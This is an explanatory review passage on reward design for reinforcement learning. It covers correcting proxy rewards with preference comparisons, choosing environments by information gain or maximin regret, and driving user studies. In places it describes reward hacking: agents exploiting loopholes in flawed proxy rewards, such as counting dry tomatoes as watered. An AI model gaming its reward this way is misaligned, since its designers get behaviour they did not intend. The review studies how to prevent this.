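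For each pair, write $\xi_p$ for the preferred trajectory and $\xi_o$ for the other. Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the person, and $D^-$ the pairs that it ranks wrongly. Leaving aside ties, the correction minimises

$$\mathcal L(g)=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\xi_p)^2+g(\xi_o)^2\right]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\xi_p)^2$$

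where $g(\xi)$ is the total correction along a trajectory. The first term is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, $-\sum\log\sigma(\hat R(\xi_p)-\hat R(\xi_o))$, which falls as the corrected reward ranks more pairs correctly. The second term discourages any change where the proxy was already right. Where the proxy was wrong, the third term discourages raising the score of the preferred trajectory, so the easiest fix is to lower the score of the other one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the number of pairs in $D^+$ grows.

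The third term matters when there are options that nobody has compared yet. Suppose the airline offers a $10 overnight flight, an $11 daytime flight and a $12 daytime flight, all nonstop. Alice's proxy, price + 5 × stop, buys the overnight flight. The reference policy buys the $12 flight, which she prefers. The program could fix the ranking by raising the $12 flight's score by more than 2, but then it would buy the $12 flight. If it lowered the overnight flight's score by the same amount instead, it would buy the $11 flight, which is the one she really wants.

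This works because her proxy overvalued the bad option and was accurate about the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high somewhere. But the method can get stuck if the proxy undervalues the best option. Suppose Alice had also added a mistaken $5 penalty for a small airline that sells a $9 daytime flight. After the first repair, the program buys the $11 flight, which both Alice and the proxy rank above the $12 one. The loss then leads to no further changes, so she never sees the $9 flight.

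### How well the repairs worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. Three came from Pan and colleagues' work on flawed rewards, and the fourth was a simple grid world.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID lockdowns | Ignores political cost | Imitates real government policies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost before health | Imitates a few runs of a hand-tuned controller | 1,521 |
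| Highway merging | Rewards average speed | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program that knew the true reward supplied the answers, with some random errors. It was used instead of people because paying experts for this many comparisons would have cost too much.

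After two rounds of repair, the method's agents scored higher on the true reward than agents from any competing method in every task except highway merging, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. By the end, the method's agents had also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. With nine runs per task, the method's advantage over every competitor was statistically significant in at least one round for every task except highway merging.

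Both the loss and the contrast with the reference policy contributed. When the researchers used only the ordinary comparison loss, results became less stable and scores fell. In the tomato task, the correction gave too much credit to the places the reference policy visited, and the agent stopped exploring elsewhere. Competing methods that chose their comparisons differently still needed more comparisons in every task except highway merging, even when the researchers gave them the full loss.

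The reference policy could be very poor, and replacing it with a randomly initialised one hardly changed the results. The written reward mattered more. When the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato task, the method never came close to the best behaviour. They recommend learning from scratch in that case.

At about the same time, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) developed a similar additive correction in *Residual Reward Models*, without the extra loss terms or the reference policy. It worked well on robot tasks. In one simulated button-pressing task where 10% of the answers were wrong, their robot succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a method that learned from comparisons alone. But with 15% wrong answers, their robot's success rate fell to 46.0%.

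When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this simpler correction on the tomato task, it failed. The proxy sent the agent straight to the sprinkler, so every comparison was between two trips to the sprinkler. Trips that watered more tomatoes on the way were preferred, so the correction increased the reward for those few tomatoes and gave the agent even less reason to visit the others. The researchers suspect that the robots did better because their written rewards at least led them towards the goal. In several of the robot tasks, the written reward was the robot hand's distance from the object.

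### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret during learning grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It applies only to a version of the method that switches to the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain when a comparison with the reference policy would not be informative enough. The researchers checked the bound on three random problems with six states each. The version in the main experiments always uses the reference policy, so the bound does not apply to it.

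For that simpler version, they prove that if a round of repair leaves the agent's policy unchanged, the policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof requires error-free answers, a comparison of every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and a correction that fits every answer. It also assumes that the answers depend on how far each trajectory's decisions fall short of the best ones. The simulated answers were noisy and depended on total reward instead. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. It is very weak when the reference is random, so the evidence for good performance in that test is only experimental.

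A repaired reward can also fail when a new agent trains on it for longer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the final rewards for the lockdown, insulin and traffic tasks. All three rewards led to near-optimal behaviour after the usual amount of training. Further training improved the lockdown agent, but the insulin agent eventually got worse. The researchers advise training for only as many steps as the repair process used.

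That limit is serious in practice. The comparisons corrected the loopholes that agents found within a certain amount of training, and an agent that trains for longer may find others. A team that upgrades its agent would have to collect new comparisons, just as it would have to repeat its tests of a hand-written reward.

### Should anyone write a reward at all?

Many researchers skip the written reward and learn the reward entirely from comparisons. The main argument is that people judge behaviour better than they write formulas, a premise that Mindermann and colleagues share. The hungry-and-thirsty experiment supports this premise, since about half of the participants wrote rewards whose best policy failed the task. Comparing two video clips also requires no knowledge of reinforcement learning. Finally, the tomato task showed that a misleading written reward can keep the agent away from the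 behaviour it needs to learn about.

People can give good information this way when the questions are well chosen. *CRED* (2026) chooses both the environments and the trajectories that people compare. In its user study, the learned rewards for a tabletop robot task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the target reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of choosing questions. As in Ratner and colleagues' studies, though, the researchers told participants what to prefer.

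One reason to start with a written reward is that it can reduce the amount of human feedback needed. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' simulations, repairing a reward took far fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch in most tasks. The most direct evidence from people comes from Cao and colleagues, whose five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot opening a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often when the answers corrected a simple written reward than when it learned from comparisons alone. This was a small study of one task, but the result agrees with the simulations.

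A written reward can also express a goal that comparisons leave ambiguous. In the tomato task, the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, which a designer could write in a line of code. The method that learned from scratch was given 1,800 comparisons, and in many of them the agent that visited more tomatoes won. Every comparison was consistent with both the true reward and a reward for standing on a tomato square. The method learned the second, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

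The usefulness of comparisons also depends on the model used to interpret them. One common model assumes that people prefer whichever behaviour earns more total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that choices matched this assumption 54.8% of the time in the control group, and 65.2% of the time after the researchers tried to steer people towards it. A wrong model of the designer affects written rewards too, but she can at least read the reward she wrote.

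*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) takes this last point further. People write down measurable outcomes that matter to them, such as trip time and cost, and comparisons set only the weights. The result is a short formula that anyone can inspect. Each comparison cuts the set of remaining weights with a plane through its centre, so the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes, $n$. However, the method treats every answer as certain, so one careless reply from Alice could permanently rule out her true weights, just as an infinite $\beta$ would. Shi and Knox present the theory but have not tested it on people.

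*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested a similar division of labour in simulation, with language models drafting the features and comparisons setting the weights. When the answers to the comparisons came from the true reward, with or without noise, the resulting rewards usually agreed with the true reward better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. In the insulin task, when a second model answered the comparisons from a realistic written description of the goal, agreement was 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.27 for direct writing. The method did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic goals, and it needed many more calls to the language model.

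On this evidence, a designer who can write a roughly sensible reward should do so and then use comparisons to correct it or set its weights. Learning from comparisons alone makes more sense when nobody can write a reward that leads the agent toward useful behavior. Better studies of people could change this advice, because none of these experiments measured how long the same person takes to write a reward and how long they take to answer enough comparisons to replace it.

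Both methods that set weights by comparison can use questions about behaviour that no agent has produced. A program could offer Alice a choice between paying $10 to fly overnight and $12 to fly by day, even if its development set contained only daytime flights. This avoids the failure Mindermann and colleagues described, provided somebody has listed overnight flights as a feature. It is less clear that people can judge an imagined drive or course of treatment from a list of feature totals, especially when the combination is physically impossible. If they can't, the program has to find or build a real environment in which the missing feature makes a difference.

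## Choosing the next environment to show the designer

Suppose the development set includes a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight, both nonstop. Alice's program still gives candidates A (no penalty for flying overnight) and B (a penalty of 3) a probability of one half each. It can show her this pair and ask for a reward that buys the right flight. If $\beta=1$ and equal shares of the available proxies lead to each flight, her possible answers have these probabilities:

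| Her reward buys | If A is true | If B is true | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $6 overnight flight | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| The $8 daytime flight | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.78 bits after the first answer or 0.58 after the second. Averaging the reduction over both answers, weighted by their probabilities, gives an expected information gain of 0.30 bits. Asking Alice to choose between two daytime flights would gain nothing, since A and B predict the same answers. A question that includes an overnight flight may also reveal little. If the daytime flight cost $16, Alice would almost certainly choose the overnight one under both candidates, and the gain would be less than 0.001 bits.

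If she writes a reward that penalises overnight flights enough to make the $8 flight the better choice, the average penalty rises from 1.5 to 2.6. A program that plans with average weights then buys the $12 daytime flight over the $10 overnight one, which is correct if B is true. But if B is true, there is a 27% chance that she will mistakenly write a reward that favours the overnight flight instead. The probability of B then falls to 0.23, and the program makes the same bad purchase as before with more confidence. Overall, asking one question cuts the expected regret on the later purchase from 0.50 to 0.25.

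### The outer decision problem

He and Dragan treat choosing environments as an outer decision problem that contains the car's driving problem. The agent in the outer problem is the program that assists the designer.

- **State:** the set of environments shown so far, together with the true weights $w^*$. The program sees the set but not the weights.
- **Action:** add one environment from the development set.
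- **Observation:** the designer's revised proxy, with probabilities given by the designer model.

The set grows by one environment each round, and $w^*$ never changes. Part of the state is hidden, so this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, as He and Dragan called it in a 2020 workshop version of the paper.

The program should choose environments $M_1,\dots,M_T$ that lead to high true reward in deployment:

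$$\max_{M_1,\dots,M_T}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\text{deployment}}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim b_T}\left[R_{w^*}(\xi_{w,M})\right]$$

Here $b_T$ is the posterior after the designer has answered all $T$ questions. The formula uses the true reward to score a trajectory planned in a sampled deployment environment with weights sampled from the posterior.

The program can't compute this, because it doesn't have the deployment environments or $w^*$. It could use the development set and its posterior instead, but the search would still be enormous. The development set that He and Dragan use has about 274,000 environments, so there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to choose three in order, and the best third choice depends on the designer's first two answers.

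Their substitute is to choose the environment with the largest expected information gain about the weights:

$$f(M)=H[w]-\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim b_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w\sim P(\tilde w\mid w',M)}\left[H[w\mid\tilde w,M]\right]$$

The first term is the entropy of the current posterior $b_i$. For the second, the program treats some weights $w'$ from the posterior as the true ones, predicts the proxy a designer with those weights would write for $M$, and computes the entropy that would remain.

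This substitute is aimed at learning all of $w^*$, which is more than the program needs. To choose between the $10 and $12 flights, Alice's program only has to determine whether her overnight penalty is above 2.

### One round of the method

In each round, the program updates its posterior, which it represents as 500 weight vectors, called particles. It then draws 64 candidate environments at random from the development set and plans a trajectory for every weight vector in every candidate. It uses these trajectories to compute $f(M)$ for each candidate and shows the designer the one with the highest score.

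The update multiplies the old posterior by the probability of the new proxy:

$$b_{i+1}(w)\ \propto\ b_i(w)\,P(\tilde w\mid w,\mathcal M)$$

In independent mode, $\mathcal M$ contains only the new environment. In joint mode, it contains every environment shown so far.

Joint mode therefore counts old environments again in every round. Take candidate C, under which Alice cares only about price. Her first proxy led to buying the nonstop, which multiplied the odds of A over C by about 3.7. If she leaves the stop penalty alone while she works on other things, the joint update applies that factor again each round. After five rounds, the odds are about 650 to 1, although she thought about stops only once. He and Dragan acknowledge that the update assumes each proxy is independent of the earlier ones. Their workshop version avoided the repetition by starting from the original prior each round and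 using only the latest proxy.

When the designer adds a feature, the program goes back to the prior and combines all the proxies so far:

$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_n)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi_i)}{Z_i(w)}$$

The feature totals $\tilde\phi_i$ now include the new feature, measured along the trajectory that each old proxy produced. He and Dragan sample from this posterior with a Metropolis-type algorithm.

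The recomputation works well if Alice adds an overnight feature after seeing the $6 flight, because her first proxy has no effect on the new weight. But if she had already accepted an overnight flight without noticing when it left, the recomputation would treat that purchase as a judgement about overnight flights. Its normalising constant covers proxies that use the new feature, as if she could have written one at the time.

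### Shortcuts and computing cost

The formula for $f(M)$ uses imagined answers from the designer, which are proxies sampled from the designer model, including bad ones. He and Dragan's boldest shortcut is to assume instead that a designer with weights $w'$ will write exactly $w'$. The program already has the trajectory for those weights, so it needs no further planning. They report that the shortcut works well in practice.

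The shortcut does ignore the chance that the designer will make a mistake. This hardly matters for the $6 and $8 flights, where the estimated gain is 0.32 bits and the correct value is 0.30. But if the daytime price rises to $8.90 and B is true, the two flights have costs of 9 and 8.90, so Alice is almost as likely to pick the wrong one as the right one. The correct gain is then only 0.22 bits, but the shortcut still gives 0.32, the same as for a question she would answer clearly.

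He and Dragan also simplify the extra term that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added to the normalising constant. They pair each candidate's weights with the feature totals of the designer's proxy, which avoids planning with each candidate inside the sampling loop. This saves a lot of time, but the term no longer protects against overrating some candidates.

Even with these savings, 500 weight vectors and 64 environments make 32,000 planning problems per round. He and Dragan's software solved 2.57 problems a second when it planned for one environment at a time, and about 158 a second in batches of 500. A round would take about 3.5 hours the first way and 3.4 minutes the second. They report four minutes for the whole proposal step on a rented cloud machine. A designer could put up with that wait, but it requires batch planning.

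Scoring all 274,000 development environments would take ten days per round, so the program scores a random sample of 64. The best of the 64 has a 96% chance of being in the top 5% of the whole set, which is good enough for finding a useful environment to show the designer. Sampling is much less suited to finding rare environments. If one environment in a thousand exposes a particular mistake, a round's sample has a 6% chance of including one, and the chance over ten rounds is 47%.

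The particles are also sparse, since five hundred points in six dimensions are about as dense as a grid with three values for each weight. Resampling only copies existing weight vectors, so it doesn't produce better ones.

### How much is it worth to choose?

A designer without assistance also learns from new environments, but she has to wait for them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) mathematically compared choosing environments with waiting for them. In their model, a person's hidden reward for each state stays the same across tasks, and each task adds a known reward. For example, the known reward might be for parking a car and the hidden reward for courtesy to other drivers. The person shows the agent the best behaviour in a task, without errors.

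When the agent can construct any task, it can find the hidden rewards by binary search. It builds an environment where each state offers two actions, staying put or moving to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays, the state's hidden reward plus the known reward set by the agent is at least zero. The agent then adjusts the known reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. For example, it could vary the discount on overnight flights until Alice switches. Each demonstration covers every state at once, so ten are enough to find each hidden reward to within 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are.

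When tasks arrive from outside, the agent proposes a policy and sees a demonstration only if the policy loses more than $\epsilon$. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weights still possible and plans with its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm fits a new one around the rest. With $d$ features, it makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

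mistakes, whatever the order of the tasks. For six features and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 385. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. An agent that waits therefore pays for every additional feature with more mistakes on real tasks, while the agent that chooses does not.

He and Dragan's program falls between the two. It can choose environments, but only from the development set, and its designer makes errors. Amin and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed and the agent can change only the known reward. If a combination of features has the same total under every possible behaviour, as the overnight feature does in Alice's daytime pair, demonstrations will not reveal its weight, however many there are.

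### Searching for failures directly

A program could also look for places where the current reward is likely to go wrong. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) started from the quantity that matters, how much the user's answer will improve the agent's performance in use. They could not compute it, for the same reason as He and Dragan, so they used four substitutes instead of one and generated a separate query for each. A neural network generates the behaviour, and the user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe.

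| Behaviour the user sees | Purpose | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Several learned reward models disagree about it | Settle uncertain cases | Worse results in digit recognition and navigation |
| It has the highest predicted reward | Catch reward hacking | No harm in navigation |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Find unsafe states | The largest drop in a car-racing game |
| It differs most from earlier queries | Cover the space | Digit recognition got worse at first, then better |

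The high-reward queries are the most direct search for failures. In the navigation task, a few demonstrations led up and to the right towards a goal, and the first reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The early high-reward queries therefore appeared in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

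Agents in this task trained in one corner and were tested from the opposite one, with a trap near the new starting point. Agents trained on invented queries never entered the trap, while those trained on real trajectories from the first corner had never encountered it and failed 75% of the time. The researchers built the task to show this difference, and all the users were simulated. When the learned rewards were tested in the training environment, real trajectories worked as well as invented queries or better.

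Invented behaviour also has to make sense to the person who judges it. Reddy and colleagues' method has a setting that controls how much realism to give up for a more valuable query. In navigation, the method needed queries that no real trajectory could have produced, but in car racing, strictly feasible queries worked best, partly because infeasible ones were hard to interpret.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, search for failures with a single criterion. An expert demonstrates the task in each environment, and the program picks the next one by *maximin Bayesian regret*:

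$$\max_{M}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim b}\left[\text{regret of policy }\pi\text{ in }M\text{ under }w\right]$$

For each environment, the program finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current posterior $b$. That regret is the environment's score, and the program picks the environment with the highest score. For the $6 and $8 flights, buying the overnight flight has an expected regret of 0.5 and buying the daytime flight has an expected regret of 1, so the environment scores 0.5. An environment with two daytime flights at different prices scores zero.

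The first test used a grid maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the program could move the walls. After two demonstrations in each of three chosen mazes, the program had identified every goal and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so the program never learned about the others. Placing walls at random also worked poorly, and sometimes blocked the expert in.

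In larger simulations, the program could choose among 20 environments, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in 10 others. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
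| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The method achieved the best overall results among those that learn a reward. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions without learning a reward scored 130. The evidence for using several environments is stronger than the evidence for choosing them by regret. Random choice did slightly better in two tasks, and the difference between the first two columns is less than twice its standard error in all four. The large simulations also used a rough version of the criterion, which replaces the posterior with one reward estimate per environment. The computation this version needs grows with the square of the number of rounds.

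### When information and failures coincide

In He and Dragan's driving tests, their program tended to propose environments where the current reward failed, even though it does not search for failures. This happens because an environment is informative when the remaining weights favour different behaviours there, so that no single behaviour is best under all of them. The current proxy produces one behaviour, which is therefore wrong under some of those weights. For example, Alice's first proxy would lead to buying the $6 overnight flight, which is a failure if B is true.

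The two criteria can lead to exactly the same choice. If the program could set the price difference between an overnight and a daytime flight, a difference of $1.50, halfway between the two candidate penalties, would be the most informative and would also give the highest maximin regret.

They differ when the stakes are very small. Suppose the program is equally unsure whether Alice would pay 20 cents for a window seat. If she never made mistakes, a question about seats could gain a full bit, as much as one about overnight flights, even though the answer hardly matters. Kleine Buening and colleagues object to entropy-based criteria on similar grounds, because these can lead to questions about parts of the reward that no good policy will ever encounter. He and Dragan's designer model reduces the problem. With $\beta=1$, Alice chooses almost at random when only cents are at stake, so the best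 seat question gains just 0.002 bits.

A rare but serious possibility is harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alice would pay $1,000 to avoid changing planes in a certain country, and otherwise she doesn't care. Asking her about a route through that country that saves $100 gains at most 0.08 bits, since the program is already 99% sure of the answer. Asking about the $6 and $8 flights gains more information. But the expected regret of taking the route is $9, compared with $0.50 for the flights, so under maximin regret the question about the country comes first. For a car, the rare possibility might be a collision, and I expect most designers would want to be asked about that too.

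Regret also provides a stopping point. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin regret reaches zero, planning with the average of the posterior is optimal in every environment in the set. Information gain can stay above zero long after that, while the program refines weights that no longer change any decision. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information from a question as how much the answer will reduce the error on the final task, and picks the question with the largest reduction in the worst case over possible answers.

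Neither criterion helps when every candidate shares a mistake. If the program's list of features leaves out overnight flights, its candidates agree about the $6 flight, so both the information gain and the expected regret are zero.

### Guarantees and newer methods

The strongest case for choosing by information comes from Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, with high probability and once the program has enough data,

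$$\text{regret in }M\ \le\ g(M)\times c$$

The gain $g(M)$ is large when behaviour in $M$ depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about. Because the factor $c$ is the same for every environment, the environment with the largest gain also has the highest upper bound on regret, though the actual regret there may be small. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's degree of randomness is known.

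The program first takes the environments in turn, because it needs a rough estimate of the reward before it can estimate the gains reliably. It then switches to choosing the environment with the largest estimated gain. After the switch, the guaranteed upper bound on regret falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are.

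Villin and colleagues compared this with the regret criterion on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each program chose among ten environments for 100 demonstrations. They then measured the worst regret in 1,000 new environments, so lower numbers are better.

| How the program chose | Environments all differ to a similar degree | Some differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
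| In turn, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Maximin regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| In turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Choosing by information did better than choosing by regret, even though the test measured regret. The initial phase that the theory requires was unnecessary here. When the environments all differed to a similar degree, most of the improvement came from using more than one, but careful choice mattered much more when a few environments stood apart from the rest. The problems were tiny and the simulated expert behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so these results don't establish which criterion is better for people.

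In a test with 100 mazes, the program that used information gain from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. These mazes were informative because Villin and colleagues' expert moves at random when all the squares it can reach have the same reward, so the program can infer this from its movements. An environment can therefore be informative even if it contains no failure and no way to succeed. Kleine Buening and colleagues had regarded mazes with no route to a goal as useless, and counted it an advantage that their criterion avoids them.

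A second theorem covers environments outside the available set. More demonstrations shrink only part of the regret there, because the rest comes from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a related result: in a single environment, even unlimited feedback of several kinds leaves the reward ambiguous. Their method first picks environments that rule out different sets of weights, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same budget, it led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly. The method is for a teacher who already knows the true reward, though, and a designer like Alice doesn't.

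The remaining option is to build environments. *CRED* treats the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of the roads in a delivery area, as settings to adjust. It scores a few combinations by information gain, fits a statistical model to predict the scores of untried ones, and uses the predictions to decide what to try next. In simulation, this usually led to more accurate rewards than scoring the same number of random environments, which suggests a way to improve on He and Dragan's 64 random candidates. The search still takes a lot of computation, because every combination it tries requires a new set of plans. It is also limited to the settings that somebody has provided, so a flight generator with no setting for departure time will never produce an overnight flight.

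## Tests of assisted reward design in simulated driving

In He and Dragan's driving task, the self-driving car starts in the middle of the highway and has to merge into the left lane while two other cars drive straight ahead at constant speed. Only the starting positions of those two cars and of two cones change from scene to scene. Each scene lasts ten time steps, and the self-driving car replans every five.

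Rounding the positions to a grid gave about 91,000 deployment environments, against 274,000 for development. The two sets differ in one respect: in deployment, the other cars start within a narrower sideways range centred on the self-driving car. This makes crowded scenes more common. He and Dragan measure crowding with a simple score:

$$\text{difficulty}=\sum_{\text{cars}}\frac{1}{\text{distance}}+\sum_{\text{cones}}\frac{1}{\text{distance}}$$

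A cone one unit away adds 1 to the score, and a cone ten units away adds 0.1. Direction makes no difference, so a cone behind the car counts as much as one the same distance ahead. In both sets, a few scenes are far more crowded than the rest.

### Simulated designers

In the first experiment, a program plays the designer. It has one fixed set of true weights and writes noisy proxies according to the designer model. He and Dragan compared three ways of choosing the next environment to show it:

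- the candidate with the largest expected information gain, as in assisted reward design
- a random development environment
- the most difficult environment by the crowding score

All three methods began with the same environment, ran for nine rounds and used the same inference, so any difference between their results comes from the choice of later environments. The researchers then planned with each posterior's average weights in 500 deployment environments and measured the relative regret. They also measured what happens when the car optimizes the designer's proxy reward as written.

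Choosing by information gain led to lower regret than both alternatives and the literal proxy. This held whether the designer wrote one reward for all the environments or a separate one for each, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). He and Dragan show the sizes of the differences only in plots. They repeated the experiment from only six starting points according to the main text, or five according to the appendix.

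The difficult scenes did poorly, even though deployment was more crowded than development and practising on crowded scenes should have been good preparation. Selecting scenes by their crowding score kept producing similar ones, and He and Dragan suggest that earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with the problems in them. Some scenes with a low score still caused failures, including the nearly empty road where the car crashed.

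To check whether the proposed environments really exposed mistakes, they computed a ratio for each one:

$$r(M)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim b}\left[\text{regret}(w,M)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim b}\ \mathbb{E}_{M'\sim\text{deployment}}\left[\text{regret}(w,M')\right]}$$

The numerator is the average regret in the proposed environment $M$ when the car plans with weights drawn from the current posterior $b$. The denominator is the same average over the deployment environments. If those weights lose 10% of the available reward in the proposed scene and 2% in a typical deployment scene, the ratio is 5, which means the current errors lose unusually much reward in the proposed scene. Computing regret requires the true weights, so the ratio can be used to evaluate the program's choices afterward, but the program can't use it to make them.

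Environments chosen for information gain had the highest ratios, but the measure favors a method that is already ahead. A scene with a regret of 10% gets a ratio of 10 for a method whose deployment regret is down to 1%, but only 5 for a method still at 2%. The fairest comparison is at the first proposal, when all three methods have seen the same single environment.

### Fourteen roboticists

For the second experiment, He and Dragan recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and ran the sessions over Zoom. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four consecutive rounds with each of the three methods, from each of three random starting points. The order of the methods varied between people. The paper gives the total as 36 reward designs, but this is probably the number per expert (four rounds × three methods × three starting points),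 since 36 designs would make only nine four-round sessions, fewer than one for each expert.

The experts aimed for the driving they themselves preferred. This makes the study more realistic than Ratner and colleagues' experiments on independent design, where participants had to reproduce a path the researchers showed them. But nobody knows the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan couldn't compute regret and instead ran seven checks on the resulting trajectories.

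| Check | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Overspeed | Driving above a maximum speed |
| Underspeed | Driving below a minimum speed, for example by backing up |
| Discomfort | Steering or accelerating too hard |
| Collision | Coming within a set distance of another car |
| Crash with an object | Coming within a set distance of a cone |
| Off track | Crossing the left or right fence |
| Wrong lane | Entering the wrong lane while merging |

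He and Dragan left these checks out of the reward the car optimised because failing one is sometimes right, as when a driver brakes hard on seeing an accident.

Rewards designed with the information-gain method caused the fewest violations on average in the deployment environments. The paper again shows the sizes of the differences only in a plot, and it reports no significance test for this experiment. The count is also crude because it adds one for every time step in which a check fails, so a car that drives slightly too fast for three steps scores worse than a car that hits a cone for one. The researchers set the thresholds, so an expert who liked brisk driving could be charged with violations even when the car drove as she wanted.

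The experts also watched how the car drove under their current reward in each newly proposed scene. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and He and Dragan used the difference between the two ratings to score how bad the driving was. By this measure, the failures were worse in scenes chosen by information gain than in those chosen by the crowding score. These ratings are more relevant to the method's purpose than the violation counts, because they come from the person whose reward is being tested.

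An earlier workshop version of the paper (He and Dragan, 2020) reached the same conclusions with a different set-up. The reward had 11 features instead of six, and the program recomputed its posterior from the original prior each round. He and Dragan answered the design questions themselves, without knowing which method had chosen each scene. Instead of using ratings, they measured exposure by counting violations in the proposed scene. Results from two researchers testing their own method are weak evidence about other designers, but the agreement between the versions suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on one particular feature list or update rule.

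### Near misses that broke no rule

Engineers already have a simpler way to look for bad scenes. They search for ones where the car breaks a rule, which He and Dragan note is common in industry. The workshop slides *Assistive Robust Reward Design* (Dragan and He, 2020) show two edge cases that such a search might well have found. In one, the car braked hard and stopped, and in the other, it crashed.

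The later paper includes failures that a search for rule violations would have missed. Among the proposed scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, He and Dragan found several in which the car broke none of the seven rules. In three of them, it narrowly avoided a collision. Tailgating also breaks none of the rules.

The reason is that a violation count is zero wherever no rule is broken. Suppose the collision check fails within one car width. Passes at 1.1 and 3 widths both score zero, so the search ranks the two scenes equally. Under a bell-shaped penalty of $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance in car widths, the penalty is 0.55 for the close pass and 0.01 for the wide one. How much that difference matters depends on the designer's weights for closeness, speed and effort. A scene where the car barely gets past is good for learning those weights, because the designer has to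 decide whether the time saved justified passing so closely.

A team could catch these cases by doubling the distance in the collision check, but the check would then also flag close passes that are normal in slow traffic. Allowing for those passes means trading distance against speed, which is the problem the reward function was supposed to solve. Still, some useful rules are easy to write. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a pilot study at ANYbotics, a maker of legged robots, in which a tool called Surrealist generated obstacle courses to make navigation software fail. The researchers counted failures to reach the goal and how often a safety layer stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. Half the participants found the generated scenes harder than the ones they usually built by hand, and all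 the engineers rated the tool as effective at uncovering unknown failures, though one still wanted to retest on a real robot.

The near misses show that a fixed set of rules leaves out some informative cases, but not how often, because He and Dragan chose the examples for their high ratings. They also didn't test a rule search as a fourth method, so their results don't show whether it leads to worse rewards after the same number of revisions. A team with a decent list of rules has good reason to use both kinds of search, since a crash needs fixing whether or not it is informative about the weights.

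### How demanding the tests were

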